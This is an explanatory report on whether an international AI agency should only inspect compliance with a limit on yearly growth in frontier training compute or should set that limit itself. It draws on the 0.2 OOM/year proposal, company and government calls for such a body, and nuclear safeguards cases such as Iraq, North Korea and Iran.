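# Inspecting or making the rules: what power an international AI agency could hold over a limit on compute growth

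## The proposed limit and the two kinds of agency

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which states would jointly oversee the development of the most powerful AI systems. Company leaders have called for one since 2023, and a group of heads of government did so in 2026, but none exists yet. It is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses. An agency could hold power over a limit by checking whether states keep to a number they have agreed elsewhere, or by setting the number itself. Which of these powers states might realistically grant depends on the limit. One candidate is a limit on how fast the computing power behind frontier AI may grow from year to year.

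### Ceilings and growth allowances

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. In a training run, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal values until it performs well. The size of the run is the total number of operations it uses, regardless of how fast the machines are. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest size anyone has carried out. The numbers are so large that researchers usually describe growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

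The simplest limit on compute is a fixed ceiling, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling needs a number and a way of counting, and it stays the same until states agree to change it. A compute growth allowance limits how much the largest permitted training run may grow each year. It slows development without stopping it, and it has more parts than a ceiling. It needs a baseline (the size of the largest permitted run on a starting date), a yearly growth rate, and a counting rule that defines which computations belong to one training run. Someone must also have the authority to revise these parts, because chips, training methods and knowledge of the risks all change.

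If B is the baseline in year y₀ and r is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the largest permitted run in year y is B × 10^(r(y − y₀)). Small differences in r compound. A rate of 0.2 allows a hundredfold increase over ten years, and a rate of 0.3 allows a thousandfold increase. An error in B shifts the limit by a fixed number of years. At 0.2 OOM a year, a baseline ten times too high permits runs on the first day that should have been allowed only five years later.

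### The proposal of 0.2 OOM a year

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, posted in spring 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, gives an example of such an allowance. It proposes that humanity's training runs grow by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year between 2020 and 2050, a figure taken from the AI researcher Jaime Sevilla. Since 10^0.2 is about 1.58, the largest permitted run would grow by about 58% a year, doubling in about 18 months and growing tenfold in five years. When the post appeared, actual training runs were growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, more than tripling annually. At that pace, they would grow 100,000-fold in ten years, while the same growth would take 25 years under the proposed limit.

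The baseline is 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022, more than a year before the post appeared. If the baseline were the state of the art on the day of the negotiation, any party that wanted a looser limit would gain by stalling, so the author deliberately picked an earlier date and hoped that others would converge on it. As a result, the leading company, OpenAI, had already exceeded the limit. Its GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly eighteen times the allowance for that year. Under the proposed schedule, OpenAI would have had to wait until the end of March 2029 to train it.

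*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* counts compute using a measure called "effective training footprint". An untrained model has a footprint of zero, and training adds every operation it uses. A developer who starts from an existing model inherits its footprint, and a system that combines several models has the sum of their footprints. If a company takes a base model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spends another 10²⁴ on further training, the footprint is 6 × 10²⁴, just inside the 2026 limit of 6.31 × 10²⁴. Under the final clause of the definition, if an innovation divides the compute needed for a given performance by some factor, the footprint of every model that benefits from it is multiplied by the same factor. If the company had used a new method that halves the compute needed, its model would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and break the limit. This clause turns a count of operations into a measure of effective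 compute, which tracks what a given amount of hardware can achieve. Somebody therefore has to decide how large each improvement was, and the post leaves that to future consultations.

The author chose not to attach a justification or a policy to the number, following the model of the Paris climate agreement's 2°C target, which gave governments, companies and campaigners with different motives one measurable goal. The post still includes some reasons for the number. Machine learning grew at roughly 0.2 OOM a year before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current period of fast scaling. The author also believes that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little social benefit. Much of the argument depends on this five-to-ten-year estimate, but the post offers no evidence for it.

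Readers' main objection was compute overhang. Chips keep improving whether or not anyone may use them for a large training run. If the limit rises more slowly than hardware improves, unused capacity builds up, and a developer who ignores the rule can leap far ahead of everyone who obeys it. The commenter who raised this wanted the limit to grow slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another reader pointed out that the proposed limit, which doubles every 18 months, already does. This answers the objection about the limit's growth rate, but not about its baseline. Moore's law amounts to about 0.15 OOM a year, so the limit gains on hardware by only 0.05 OOM a year, and GPT-4 was already 1.2 OOM above the limit. If the compute that a fixed budget can buy follows Moore's law, a developer with no more than GPT-4's budget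 could break the limit until the late 2040s, and enforcement would have to hold until then. One commenter accepted this and thought that stopping defectors might still be easier than learning very quickly how to make powerful AI reliably safe.

One reader objected that a ceiling below GPT-4 would ask every state and company that had not built such a model to accept second-class status until 2029, making adoption much less likely. The reply was that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The objector answered that OpenAI, unlike those powers, could not threaten others with embargo or invasion. The problem has since grown. The schedule's limit for 2026 is less than a quarter of the compute GPT-4 used three years earlier. Any realistic treaty would need a later baseline, which would reward the delay that the author wanted to discourage.

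Two other readers proposed alternatives to a fixed formula. One noted that the 2°C target is a fixed end point, not a permitted rise per decade, and preferred a full stop until researchers could show progress in understanding their systems. The other suggested a direct limit on training compute, adjusted regularly using a basket of performance tests, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. Either proposal would require repeated judgements, and the treaty would have to specify who makes them.

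### The two mandates

Under an inspection-only mandate, states set the limit by treaty, including its baseline, rate and counting rule, and the agency checks whether they comply. Governments declare the large training runs on their territory, inspectors compare the declarations with what they find in data centres, and the agency reports any mismatch to its members. The agency can also report that the rate is too generous or that the counting rule misses a new training method, but only the states can amend the treaty. The standard example is the IAEA, whose inspectors check whether states keep the promises they made in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

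Under a rule-setting mandate, the agency itself adopts and revises the limit, with legal effect for its members. For instance, a council of member states might vote to lower the yearly rate from 0.2 to 0.1 OOM, and the new rate would apply even to states that voted against it, unless the treaty let them opt out. A state that joins such an agency agrees in advance to follow a procedure whose results it cannot foresee. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, works roughly this way. Its council adopts standards that apply to member states unless they give notice that their own practice differs. A rule-setting agency may or may not also inspect.

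### What company leaders and governments have asked for

The comparison with the IAEA entered the debate largely through OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders. It contains two proposals that readers often confuse. In the first, the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year", with a new organisation to back the agreement. This limit applies to what the systems can do, not to compute, and the post gives no figure for it. The post also presents the agreement as only one option, alongside a joint project under major governments. The second proposal is "something like an IAEA", an international authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Compute would help determine which efforts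 the authority oversees, and it would make oversight practical because outsiders can track chips and energy use. Developers below the threshold would be exempt from licences and audits.

Altman returned to the idea several times in 2026. In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that they wanted an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman proposed an American-led forum in a Financial Times opinion article. It would establish accepted standards and share the technology with nations and companies that follow the rules. This forum would be a rule-making body, with access to AI as the reward for compliance.

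The governmental text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out on 21 September. It was signed by 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The wording is cautious, and an institution could enable verification without employing any inspectors if it approved national bodies to do the work. The signatories do not say who would define the thresholds.

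In October Altman spoke to OpenAI's staff about the same choice. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that he took them through three proposals that the industry had discussed. Other outlets described the proposals: a body modelled on the IAEA, a merger of the leading laboratories along the lines of the European physics centre CERN, and a race that ends with one company in control of everyone's chips. Altman called the last of these terrible. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* says only that he appears to support the IAEA-like body, a less certain preference than the headlines suggest. Inc. Russia adds that OpenAI's leadership means to choose its position within a year.

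The accounts also differ on what the body would do. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), it would audit the most powerful systems before release and "controlar" the world's consumption of compute. The Spanish verb can mean to monitor or to restrict, whereas Inc. Russia uses a verb that means only to track. Tracking compute fits an inspection-only mandate, but an agency that restricts it may also be setting the limit, so it is unclear from these second-hand reports which kind of agency Altman favoured.

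The table sorts the requests by kind of power.

| Source | Inspecting | Rule-setting | Limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, track compute and energy | Restrict deployment, impose levels of security | A yearly rate for capability, without a figure |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | None named | Possibly: coordinated slowing, with no word on who decides | No figure |
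| SiliconANGLE on Altman's article, July 2026 | Expert analysis of capabilities and risks | Establish accepted standards | None reported |
| President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026 | Enable verification | Set standards | None |
| Infobae on Altman's staff meeting, October 2026 | Audit systems before release, monitor compute | Restrict compute, on one reading | None reported |

Several of these powers go beyond the IAEA's. The agency does not license reactors before they start up or decide how much uranium the world may use, but an authority that can hold back an AI system or cap global compute would do much the same for AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* reported a related doubt as early as 2023, that a body on the IAEA's model could monitor companies but might have no authority to shut one down for breaking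 the rules. The Call for Control has the same mismatch. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched it with Finland's president, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, A News reported. The IAEA publishes nuclear safety standards, but states are generally free to decide whether to adopt them. If the signatories want standards with legal force, ICAO is the closer model.

No government has given a figure for any of this. The Call for Control has no baseline, yearly rate or counting rule, and the word "compute" does not appear in it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated its three functions when he welcomed it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but he added no figure. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves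 the technical thresholds to later negotiation.

Company leaders have proposed limits on capability rather than compute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. The same day Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published proposals for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute, and he would have a qualified agency set the thresholds. The agency would therefore have a power to make rules, but Amodei has a national law in mind and gives no values for the thresholds. Inc. Russia reports that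 Altman had complained to his staff in October that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI and that hardly any of them were viable. States that want a compute growth allowance would therefore have to write most of it themselves or give an agency the power to write it.

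## The case for an agency that only inspects

If states write a compute growth allowance into a treaty, they need an agency only to check compliance. The main argument for limiting the agency to inspection is that a formula leaves it nothing political to decide. Anyone can calculate the largest permitted training run for 2030 or 2045 on the day the treaty is signed. A parliament that ratifies the treaty knows what it is accepting and has to consent only once. Governments still decide how fast AI may develop, a decision that affects their economies and armed forces and for which many of them answer to voters.

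States might refuse to join an agency that does more than inspect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty under which a compute limit could rise once a council of experts judged it safe. A government might disagree with the council about which risks matter most or how cautious to be. Finke expects governments to see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join. The paper nevertheless recommends that a new organisation specify the conditions for loosening the limit after a fixed period, so Finke thinks some loss of sovereignty is worth accepting.

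Nuclear history offers some support for limiting an agency to inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to one account because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Two decades later, states that would not hand over their nuclear industries agreed to let inspectors into them. Inspection demanded less of these states, but that was probably not the only reason they agreed. According to one of the reviewed works, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop the bomb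 from spreading.

An agency that only inspects may also find it easier to keep its members' trust. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA needs access to the largest data centres and to the supply chains for their chips, and that nearly everyone must believe it is interested only in the facts. If the same agency also chose the yearly growth rate, a government that disliked the rate could dismiss an unwelcome inspection report as part of a campaign to lower it. To protect the IAEA's staff from such suspicions, its founding Statute bars them from taking instructions from any government and commits member states not to influence them.

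### Who argues for it

Few writers propose an agency that only inspects. Brundage's would also audit AI systems against safety and security standards, and he leaves open who would write them. Akash Wasil, another policy researcher, comes close in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024). He values the IAEA chiefly for finding facts. It inspects, weighs evidence and reports, while the UN Security Council and individual states decide what to do. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention but kept a biological weapons programme secret until defectors exposed it.

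Wasil also helped draft a treaty for a global compute cap, published as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* also uses as its baseline. The cap would not grow each year, and the drafters expect it to fall because better methods will make it possible to train dangerous systems with less compute. States would report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are, and a conference of member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, describes the same yearly meeting.

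Except for one paragraph in Article VI, the draft is a treaty for an agency that only inspects. It leaves the decision to states and the checking to others. Under that paragraph, member states would negotiate in good faith to create an agency "responsible for adjusting" the cap. The agency could even lift the cap, given compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy human-level AI safely. The yearly conference would therefore review the cap and the future agency would change it, but the draft has no rule for a disagreement between them.

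### From obligation to declaration

The nuclear system is based on a promise between states. Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that promise, which the agency cannot add to or relax.

The IAEA was already thirteen years old when the NPT, the treaty it is best known for checking, entered into force in 1970. Its Statute allowed it to apply safeguards to any arrangement between states "at the request of the parties", and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces a safeguards system that the agency had been using since 1965. When states agreed on a new rule, they could have an existing inspectorate check compliance. An AI agency could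 start similarly, by keeping a register of chips and large data centres while governments were still arguing about how fast compute should be allowed to grow.

The NPT leaves inspectors' access to particular buildings to a separate safeguards agreement, which each state without nuclear weapons negotiates with the IAEA. Nuclear-armed states have lighter terms. The agreement should enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. Its template is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. States therefore consent at least twice, first to the rule and then to the inspections. Under a compute treaty, the second agreement would settle which data centres the agency may visit and what its inspectors may see there.

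The state then has to declare its nuclear material. It keeps national accounts and sends the IAEA an initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. After that, it reports each change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurs. Inspectors compare these reports with the operators' records and their own measurements. For each area, they calculate the "material unaccounted for", which is the difference between the recorded amount and the amount physically present, along with its margin of error.

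Under a compute growth allowance, governments would use figures from companies to declare the number, type and location of advanced chips, and then every purchase, transfer and retirement. They would also declare each large training run, with its dates, the chips it used and its total operations. Under the compute-cap treaty, states would report only their hardware. An agency could learn from that what a data centre could do, but not whether anyone had broken the limit.

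Runs are harder to check than chips. Inspectors can count chips much as they count drums of uranium, but a completed operation leaves no object to count. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ a year. In 18 days they would reach the limit that *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets for 2026, which is 6.31 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company could not account for 5% of a year's capacity, the missing operations would be enough to double a run declared at exactly the limit. A later, higher baseline would make such a gap less serious at this site, but the largest sites have many more chips. The agency would need reliable logs of what the chips were doing, and a company that wanted to cheat would have a reason to falsify them.

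### From inspection to finding

Routine nuclear inspections are narrow. Inspectors have access only to the operators' records and to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed in advance. They usually give between 24 hours' and a week's notice, although they may make some visits unannounced. At a reactor, the agency may spend at most a sixth of a person-year on routine inspections each year, or about two months of one inspector's time. The state can also reject individual inspectors, which Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) presents as one of the system's limits. If a state keeps refusing inspectors, the agency's head can take the matter to its Board of Governors.

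In a data centre, the strategic points might be the racks of chips, the network links that join them and the logs of their work. Inspectors could put seals on the racks, as they do on stores of uranium. Companies would probably worry most about their models and training methods. A rule in the nuclear agreements could help here, since it requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. Long notice would be a greater problem than it is at a reactor, because in the example above a week is more than a third of the time a run at the limit takes.

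If a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state never declared. For a compute treaty, such a place might be a building with unexplained electricity use. The agency and the state must consult first, and inspectors get the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

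Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, a committee of 35 governments. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance, and the agency can suspend the state's privileges as a member. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

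Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act on a finding that the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, without proving that a state is building a bomb. A compute treaty could use the same test. If a government kept inspectors out of a data centre, the board could report that it was unable to rule out an illegal run, so the government would gain less by hiding the evidence. However, the board's members would be governments, so even if the inspectors stayed technical and trusted, the finding that gives their work legal effect would be a political decision made by vote.

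### Iraq and North Korea

The IAEA inspects on a large scale. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year, visited over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year. Inspection may deter most states from cheating, or few of them may have wanted nuclear weapons. The count also leaves out any programme that inspectors missed.

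For years, nuclear inspectors missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium in Iraq. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. They found the programme after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider rights. The ordinary system had concentrated on whether a state's declarations were correct, and had done much less to check whether they were complete.

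The main reform was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which VERTIC's *International agreements* lists separately from the basic safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it tells the IAEA about more of its nuclear industry, including work that involves no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. But an agency that only inspects cannot extend its own rights of access very far, so the IAEA had to ask each state for further consent. The reform came six years after the discovery and did not bind states that declined it.

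The compute version of this failure would be a large data centre that nobody had declared. Brundage thinks such a site would be easier to find than a secret nuclear plant, because the chip supply chain is so concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and another, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs to print them. An agency with both companies' sales records could look for chips that no government had reported. Smaller sites would be harder to find. Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the world's ten largest data centres, but much harder to track the top hundred, let alone the top thousand. To avoid another voluntary protocol, the original treaty would have to give the agency access to the sales records.

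In North Korea, the inspectors did detect the problem. The country's safeguards agreement entered into force in 1992, and samples from its Yongbyon site soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two places there. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. The IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal that June, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, but this agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

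Detection came within about a year of the first inspections and thirteen years before the test, which gave other governments plenty of time. They used some of it to negotiate a freeze that held for eight years, but they did not stop the bomb. The case also weakens the argument that states have to consent only once, since they can later withdraw their consent. Under Article X of the NPT, a state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not brought the inspectors back.

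Miotti's draft treaty for a compute cap has a similar exit clause with six months' notice. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. That notice period would give the remaining members time to respond to a rival that was building one, but much less protection against a state that already had the chips and left to use them.

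### Iran

Iran's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* has been in force since 15 May 1974. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran had been running a secret nuclear programme. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline. The Council imposed sanctions, and later negotiations led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

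The JCPOA is a closer model for a compute growth allowance than the NPT because it set numerical limits, such as a 3.67% ceiling on uranium enrichment, whereas the NPT bans an object. Governments negotiated the numbers and the IAEA checked them. Brundage notes that the deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon. Wasil and colleagues write that IAEA reports confirmed Iran was complying, even for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. As the sanctions grew heavier, Iran began to exceed the limits. The inspections had worked, but the agreement failed because one of its main parties no longer wanted it.

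On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The resolution, quoted in Saudi Gazette, refers to Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material at several undeclared places. Eleven of the 35 members abstained. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. On the day of the vote, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to see it on 13 June. The attacks prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

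The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of that month. Later in 2025 they returned to several undamaged sites, including a research reactor in Tehran, but not to the main ones. A new Iranian law required every request to go through the Supreme National Security Council, ABNA's *Grossi* reports. A second war broke out on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has also withdrawn its approval of some inspectors, and the Board has asked it to reverse this, Rudaw reports.

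The IAEA therefore cannot say what has become of Iran's most sensitive material. It estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it could not rule out diversion of declared material. As Libnanews points out, this shows a failure of control but does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

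The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considered it unlikely that the Council would take concrete action, because Russia and China are Iran's allies and hold vetoes. When the Council met in October to hear the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, both countries voted against even the agenda. They could not block it because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but the Council only held a discussion.

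Iran has since attached several conditions to the inspectors' return. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported in November that a deputy foreign minister had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's other demands are met. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wants the IAEA to condemn the attacks first, according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial strongly critical of Tehran. Iran's envoy in Vienna told Iranian television that inspections would never return to their earlier level, as JawaPos' *Iran* reports. Members of parliament have also debated leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In late November, bills to withdraw were before parliament, awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, Kommersant (2026) reported.

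Brundage wrote his essay during the bombing of Iran. He observed that the IAEA largely had access and credibility, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but war came anyway. He still supports an IAEA for AI, but concludes that it cannot settle what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules. Inspectors also struggle with what he calls the "last mile". They can measure enriched uranium, but they find it much harder to tell whether a government has decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. A compute growth allowance avoids some of this difficulty, because a run above the limit is a breach whatever its purpose.

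The Jewish Press editorial also mentions a claim by Iran's mission in Vienna that information gathered by inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. The editorial rejects this as an excuse, but other governments may take the worry seriously. A register of the world's largest data centres would also be a list of places to attack or sabotage. Outsiders can already find many of these sites, so listing them might add little to the danger, but details of their layout would add more.

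### What detection can achieve

Defenders of an agency that only inspects can answer the usual objection, that its inspectors cannot compel anyone, by saying that compelling states was never the inspectors' job. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim to detect a diversion of nuclear material in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A credible finding of a breach gives other governments legal and political grounds to respond, and time to do so before the damage is done. This worked for a while with Iran, where the 2005 finding led to sanctions and then to an agreement that kept the country a year from a bomb. In North Korea, governments had the time and the grounds, but they could not agree on a response that worked.

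The reply depends on how much time detection leaves to respond, which may be very little with compute. If a state had to build a new data centre to break the limit, others might have four months or more. If it already had the chips, it might need only weeks, as in the example of the 18-day run. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or less, though he stresses that nobody knows yet. Any compute overhang would leave even less time, because the chips for a breach would already be in place. The IAEA's Board took five months to refer Iran to the Security Council after its 2005 finding, and fifteen months after its 2025 finding. A compute treaty would need a much faster route from a finding to a response.

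Late detection would still be useful against small breaches. If the limit rises by 0.2 OOM a year, a run twice the permitted size is about eighteen months ahead of schedule. Other states could insist that the developer shut the model down until the limit caught up, and learning of the run a few months late would do little harm. A run ten times too large is five years ahead, and by the time anyone detected it, the developer might already have gained a lasting advantage or released something dangerous.

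Someone must also be willing to act on the finding. A compute treaty that copied Article XII.C would send findings to the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto sanctions against themselves or an ally. Wasil describes how Russia did this for Syria after the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had established that Syria was breaking its obligations. The OPCW can order a challenge inspection within 12 hours of notification, a stronger right than the IAEA has, but Russia could still block sanctions.

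States could instead respond through trade. Under Article III of the NPT, no party may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. A compute treaty could forbid the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to any state the agency could not verify. Members could stop deliveries as soon as they received a finding, without waiting for the Security Council. This would put pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on one that could make its own. It also would not switch off chips a state already had. Finke mentions a more direct method from earlier proposals, in which members would hold keys to one another's AI hardware and could halt development by withholding them. The paper's own recommendations assume that no such system exists.

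## The case for an agency that writes the limit

An agency that only inspects can report that a limit has stopped working but cannot change the limit. This is the main argument for a rule-setting agency, because the drafters of a fixed formula would have to predict decades of AI development. Suppose a treaty lets training runs grow by 0.2 OOM a year, and better methods then halve the compute needed for a given performance every year. Each halving adds about 0.3 OOM to effective compute, which would therefore grow by 0.5 OOM a year even if every state complied.

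Treaties change slowly because governments have to ratify each amendment. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed to enlarge its governing Council from 36 seats to 40, which required amending its treaty. By 2025 too few had ratified the amendment, so they elected a Council of 36 again. ICAO also sets technical standards, which usually take about two years from the first review of a proposal to the day they apply. Even that is slow for AI, since training runs that grow by 0.5 OOM a year become ten times larger in two years.

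A standing body could also correct a limit that proved too loose or too strict. If the limit was stricter than the risks justified, the agency could raise it, and a government that resented the limit could press for a change instead of leaving the treaty. Governments might then accept a stricter limit at the start than they would if they expected it to be permanent.

### Proposals for a standard-setting agency

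*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards and certify the states that meet them. The organisation would judge each state's laws and regulators, while national regulators would license and inspect the companies. One reason for this division is that international staff who examined the leading laboratories could learn their methods and pass them on. States without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

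Under one possible standard, states would license any frontier model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The first figure is a threshold for scrutiny, and a developer with a licence could train a much larger model. But Trager and colleagues expect the threshold to change as algorithms improve, and updating it would require the same judgement as setting a limit on effective compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, a hundred times the example figure from the year before. The gap shows how little agreement there was on a number that a treaty would have had to fix, though it does not measure technical change alone, because the two figures come from different proposals.

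To revise such a number well, an agency has to know how efficient the best algorithms are, and companies keep them secret. Trager and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which a regulator estimates efficiency from how much compute each model used and how it scored on standard tests, without seeing the algorithms. They also suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons for it. Accepting such a recommendation for a growth limit would require a lot of trust. Under a limit on effective compute, the state with the best methods would have a reason to understate their efficiency, because admitting a large gain would tighten its own limit.

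Member states would enforce the rules, because the organisation itself would have no power to punish anyone. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Certification could itself depend on a state's passing these trade rules into law. Penalties would then apply unless a government made an effort to avoid them, whereas punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. They also warn that if one important market left, others might follow and the stronger version of the scheme could collapse.

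Their plan covers only civilian AI. They expect military arms control to take much longer and do not want civilian regulation to wait for it. Excluding military AI would leave a large gap in a growth limit, because a government could carry out a forbidden training run as a military project.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write safeguards, monitor individual companies and data centres, and eventually send inspectors. It is named after the IAEA, but it would write the safeguards it checks, which makes it partly a rule-setting agency. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. Only a few exporters would have to take part, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

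The standards would grow out of practice, as government AI safety institutes agreed on how to test models and national regulators adopted the same methods. Political leaders would settle broader questions at summits. The agency would also have a duty to promote AI, and Belfield writes that it would not seek to prevent frontier development. He thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030, which is about 5,000 times the limit for that year in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. To slow growth that much, the agency would need a different mission from the one he gives it.

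Fortune (2024) reported that a group of scientists proposed a similar international body in September 2024. It would ensure that states adopt minimum safety measures, including registering models and setting "tripwires", which are signs, agreed in advance, that a model is becoming dangerous.

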